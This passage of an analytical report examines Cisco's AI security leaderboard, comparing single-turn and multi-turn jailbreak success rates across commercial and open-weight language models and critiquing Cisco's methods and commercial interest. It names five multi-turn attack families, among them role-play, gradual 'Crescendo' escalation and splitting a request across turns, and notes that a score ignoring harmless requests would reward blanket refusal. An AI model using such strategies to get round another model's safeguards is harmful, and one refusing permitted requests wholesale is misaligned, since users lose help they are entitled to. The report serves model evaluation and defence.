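| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2–5 | 91.5–92.2 | 2–4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 2–5 | 91.4–92.1 | 2–4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 6 | 90.1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3 | 8–9 | 89.1 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 8–9 | 88.9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2–5 | 86.3 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 7 | 85.9 | 9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1 | 12 | 79.0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 13 | 11 | 66.3 | 11 |
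| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 10 | 54.3 | 12 |
| Nova Lite | 11 | 14 | 53.8 | 13 |
| Nova Micro | 12 | 15 | 52.1 | 14 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 15 | 13 | 38.8 | 15 |

Much of this order would stay the same however the two tests were weighted. In both tests, attacks succeeded less often against all nine OpenAI and Anthropic models than against Gemini, Nova Lite, Nova Micro and both Grok entries, although GPT-5.4's lead over Nova Lite in the multi-turn test is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in both tests than every model except Nova 2 Lite. Nova 2 Lite did better in the multi-turn test, but it would rank above Opus 4.5 only if that test counted for more than about 91% of the score.

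Some adjacent rankings depend on the weighting. Gemini 3 Pro is half a point ahead of Nova Lite, but raising the multi-turn weight from 50% to 51% would reverse their order. A difference that small could also be due to chance.

Conley and Chang write that single-turn performance is not a reliable proxy for multi-turn resilience. The rank correlation between the single-turn and multi-turn rankings is about 0.5, or about 0.7 without Nova 2 Lite (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). Single-turn scores are therefore of some use for a first selection, but GPT-5.4 ranks well ahead of GPT-5.4 Mini on them, even though Mini resisted multi-turn attacks much better.

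The difference may arise because single-turn tests partly measure general ability. Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on fixed adversarial prompts rise with a model's capabilities, while resistance to adaptive attacks is less strongly related to them. This fits the GPT-5.4 family, where the full model refused more single messages than the two smaller ones. It fits Gemini 3 Pro less well, since it came only tenth in the single-turn test.

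### What the leaderboard's labels and scores leave out

Cisco calls a leaderboard score of 85 or more "Excellent", 70 to 84 "Good", 50 to 69 "Fair" and anything lower "Poor". Based on the May rates, all nine OpenAI and Anthropic models are "Excellent", even though almost a quarter of multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro is "Fair". A model that blocked every single-turn attack but no multi-turn attacks would score 50, also "Fair". For a buyer building a chatbot, the multi-turn rate is therefore a better guide than the label.

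The score also leaves out harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get 100. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that avoids this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The index gives more weight to refusals and covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

The order of the Claude models could change if the score also counted how often they answer harmless requests. In Anthropic's own tests, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of harmless requests and Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%. If a new score averaged Cisco's score with the percentage of harmless requests answered, Opus 4.6 would get about 95.0 and Sonnet 4.5 about 91.9, reversing their order. Opus 4.5 would stay first with about 96.2.

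The latest leaderboard standings found are from late March 2026. Shvartsman listed Claude Opus 4.5 first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 second, GPT-5.4 Mini seventh and GPT-5.4 Nano eighth, with the scores given in the table. These ranks differ slightly from those among the fifteen models because the leaderboard covers more models.

The leaderboard's order changed between its launch on 23 March and Shvartsman's post. On launch day, Ortiz (2026) reported in *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs* that GPT-5.2 was seventh and GPT-5 Nano ninth, with Claude models in the other eight places. When Shvartsman posted, Claude models held seven places. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano had entered the top ten, either because Cisco had just added them or because their scores had changed. A top-ten place therefore depends partly on which models Cisco has tested so far. Two models from the French company Mistral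 were last.

### The five strategy families

Cisco's attackers used five main kinds of approach in conversation. Network World's *Cisco research finds standard AI safety benchmarks miss the real threat* (2026) describes them in general terms:

- Role-play: the attacker takes on a character, so that the model may see its obligations differently.
- Gradual escalation, or "Crescendo": the requests start out harmless and become more serious in small steps.
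- Refusal reframe: after a refusal, the attacker claims a different identity or purpose.
- Contextual ambiguity: vague or misleading wording hides what the attacker wants.
- Information decomposition: the attacker splits a request into parts that look harmless and spreads them over several turns.

Conley and Chang left out a sixth family, labelled "artifact", because it had too few attacks per model.

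Across all models, attack success rates range from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each family of strategies, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models is much larger, at 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points. An attacker would therefore gain far more by switching from a resistant model to a weak one than by changing strategy.

The ranking of the strategies also seems to depend on the models. In the November study of open-weight models, role-play was the least effective strategy, with a success rate of 61.7% when averaged across the rates Chang and colleagues give for each model. Contextual ambiguity was the most effective, at 65.7%. A developer who had focused on defending against contextual ambiguity after that study would not have been focusing on the strategy that worked best in May.

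Conley and Chang sensibly recommend that developers publish a separate rate for each strategy, but the wide spreads between models, which they give as a reason, are weak evidence for it. If each model had been equally vulnerable to all five strategies, the spread within each family would still have been 80.41 points, the difference between the overall rates of Grok without reasoning and Nova 2 Lite. The measured spreads aren't much larger.

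This recommendation depends on how much a model's rate changes from strategy to strategy. In November, DeepSeek v3.1 varied the most, from 71.48% under role-play to 86.91% under contextual ambiguity. The five rates for GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, were within 4 points of each other. Conley and Chang report "material variation" for several of the more resistant models in May. But with only about 93 attacks per model for each strategy, a rate of 25% has a margin of error of about ±9 points, so some of that variation is probably chance.

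### Whether any model is fully resistant

None of the multi-turn rates was zero, and Conley and Chang conclude from them that no model they tested is safe enough to eliminate the remaining risk from attackers who keep adapting.

Scoring errors probably don't explain even the lowest success rate in conversations, Nova 2 Lite's 7.89%. Cisco recorded successes for only 2.19% of the single messages sent to Claude Opus 4.5, so the share wrongly scored as successes in that test can't have been much higher. If such errors were about as common in conversations, most of the successes against Nova 2 Lite must be real, though long conversations may be harder to judge.

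The conclusion is well supported for these models, but it gives little information about how they differ, and the highest attack success rate is about 11 times the lowest. No test could have ruled the conclusion out, because even if a model had withstood all 466 attacks, the true success rate of attacks against it could still have been as high as 0.8%.

Small rates matter more when an attacker can try again. Suppose that someone makes five attempts on Nova 2 Lite, each with a 7.89% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

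1 − (1 − 0.0789)^5 ≈ 0.34, or 34%

The same calculation gives about 45% for Claude Opus 4.5, 76% for GPT-5.4 and more than 99.9% for Grok without reasoning.

The 34% figure relies on a strong assumption that attempts are independent, when a model that firmly refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. In the extreme case, attacks on Nova 2 Lite would always succeed for 7.89% of goals and never for the others, so five attempts at the same goal would succeed no more often than one. If the chance of success follows a beta distribution across goals, with a correlation of 0.3 between attempts at the same goal, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 22% of the time. The 34% is only a rough indication that a model with an 8% attack success rate gives limited protection against someone persistent.

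FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so the security of the whole group depends heavily on its weakest members. The low rates in Cisco's table are useful to a company choosing a model, but they are less reassuring for the public as long as an equally capable model with a much higher rate is available.

### The open-weight models from November 2025

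For the eight open-weight models in the November study, Chang and colleagues reported multi-turn rates from 25.86% to 92.78%.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Multi-turn ASR | Single-turn ASR | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 92.78% | 21.97% | +70.81 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | 87.02% | 16.70% | +70.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 86.18% | 12.70% | +73.48 |
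| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 79.65% | 18.07% | +61.58 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 54.20% | 6.35% | +47.85 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 48.36% | 7.42% | +40.94 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 39.66% | 6.35% | +33.32 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | Google | 25.86% | 15.33% | +10.53 |

The multi-turn rates in this table range from 1.7 (Gemma) to 8.5 (Phi-4) times the single-turn rates, a little below Cisco's range of "2x to 10x".

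Ten of the 15 commercial entries in May had a lower multi-turn ASR than any of these eight open-weight models. The open-weight models averaged 64.21%, and the commercial ones averaged 27.5%. In single-turn tests, the open-weight models averaged less, about 13% against 19%, although Cisco's prompts were probably harder in May. Amazon's two older Nova models account for much of the higher commercial average.

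The two studies don't show that keeping a model's weights private makes it safer, because the open-weight models were mostly older and some were very small. Only two companies appear in both studies. OpenAI's commercial models all had lower multi-turn rates than its open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had almost three times the rate of its open-weight Gemma. Gemma may have done well partly because a model with about one billion parameters often can't complete a complicated request.

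Commercial and open-weight models differ more clearly in how they can be filtered in practice. A developer can put filters around a commercial model and update them at any time, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports that the researchers thought Mistral, Meta and Alibaba had probably released their models expecting other developers to add protections.

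### Company priorities and the size of the gap

In its summary of the May report, Cisco concludes from both studies that the gap tends to be wider at companies that publicly emphasize capability than at those that emphasize safety. Conley and Chang don't make this claim in the report itself. Cisco doesn't say how it classified the five companies in the May test.

| Company | Entries | Gaps in the May report (points) |
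|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | +55.3 |
| xAI | 2 | +19.5 and +54.2 |
| OpenAI | 4 | about +2.6 to +21.9 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +9.0 to +12.6 |
| Amazon | 3 | −34.7 to −26.2 |

Five companies are too few to establish such a pattern. Even if Cisco had classified two companies as focused on capability before the test, and those two had then had the widest gaps, a random choice of two companies would produce the same result one time in ten.

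The gaps also vary a lot within companies. Turning on reasoning reduced Grok's gap by almost 35 points, with no change in xAI's public priorities. OpenAI's models also have widely differing gaps, although the average of about 12 points is close to Anthropic's 11.

Amazon doesn't fit either description. If Cisco ignores the minus signs, all three Nova models have wider gaps than any OpenAI or Anthropic model. If it counts negative gaps as the narrowest, Amazon ranks as the most safety-minded of the five companies, even though nearly two thirds of single-message attacks succeeded against two of its models.

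Google's results are a more serious problem for the claim. In November, Cisco named Google as a company with a stronger safety and security posture and cited Gemma's narrow gap as a sign of this, but in May Google had the widest gap of all. If Cisco still regards Google as focused on safety, the May result contradicts the pattern. If it has reclassified Google, it needs to show that it had reasons other than that result.

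The November evidence is somewhat better because Cisco also looked at what the developers had written about safety. According to Chang and colleagues, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports, and their models had gaps of 62 to 73 points. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had described steps against malicious fine-tuning (retraining a model to remove its safeguards), and their models had gaps of 11 to 70 points. Meta's model is the exception in that group. Cisco attributes this to Meta's policy of leaving much of the safety work to other developers, which is plausible, but Cisco offered that explanation after seeing the result.

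The gap between a model's single-turn and multi-turn rates is a poor measure of safety, because a model that failed every attack in both tests would have a gap of zero. Like the ratio of the two rates, the gap can grow when a model gets better at refusing single messages. Comparing companies' multi-turn rates would be more informative. By that measure, Anthropic has the most consistent record, with all five of its models in the lower band.

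Later in the same post, Cisco gives company priorities less importance, calling vulnerability in conversation a structural property of current models, whether a lab prioritizes safety or capability. Both statements could be true if every company's models are vulnerable and priorities affect only how vulnerable they are. The May results support the claim that every company's models are vulnerable much better than the claim that priorities affect the degree.

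### Cisco's commercial interest

Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that tests AI systems for weaknesses and adds guardrails. In its post on the May report, Cisco argues that if no base model is safe under repeated attack, companies need protection outside the model, and it links the findings to AI Defense. The testing tool in the November study was also part of AI Defense. Chang and colleagues state in their disclaimer that the findings are meant to highlight risks and "the value of professional AI security solutions".

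Cisco sells guardrails, so it benefits if customers believe that every model needs extra protection. This is a reason to be cautious about its choice of prompts with a high success rate, and about broad statements that no model is safe. It is less of a reason to doubt the models' ranking, since Cisco could sell guardrails to users of any of them.

The May results also don't show that AI Defense works, because Conley and Chang didn't repeat the attacks with it switched on. The high rates support adding some protection, but a customer would need that comparison to know how much AI Defense helps.

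Cisco has since formed a business tie with Anthropic, one of the companies it ranks. Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, announced on 9 November that AI Defense would use an Anthropic model to devise attacks when testing customers' systems. The leaderboard scores date from March, more than seven months earlier, and nothing Cisco has published suggests that the partnership influenced them. But because of the partnership, readers have reason to want outside confirmation of future rankings.

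FAR.AI's July tests partly confirm the order of the companies in Cisco's May results. The newer Anthropic and OpenAI models held up much better than those from Google and xAI, which splits the four companies into the same two groups as Cisco's results. FAR.AI didn't test an Amazon model, so its results can't be used to check Nova 2 Lite's first place in conversation.
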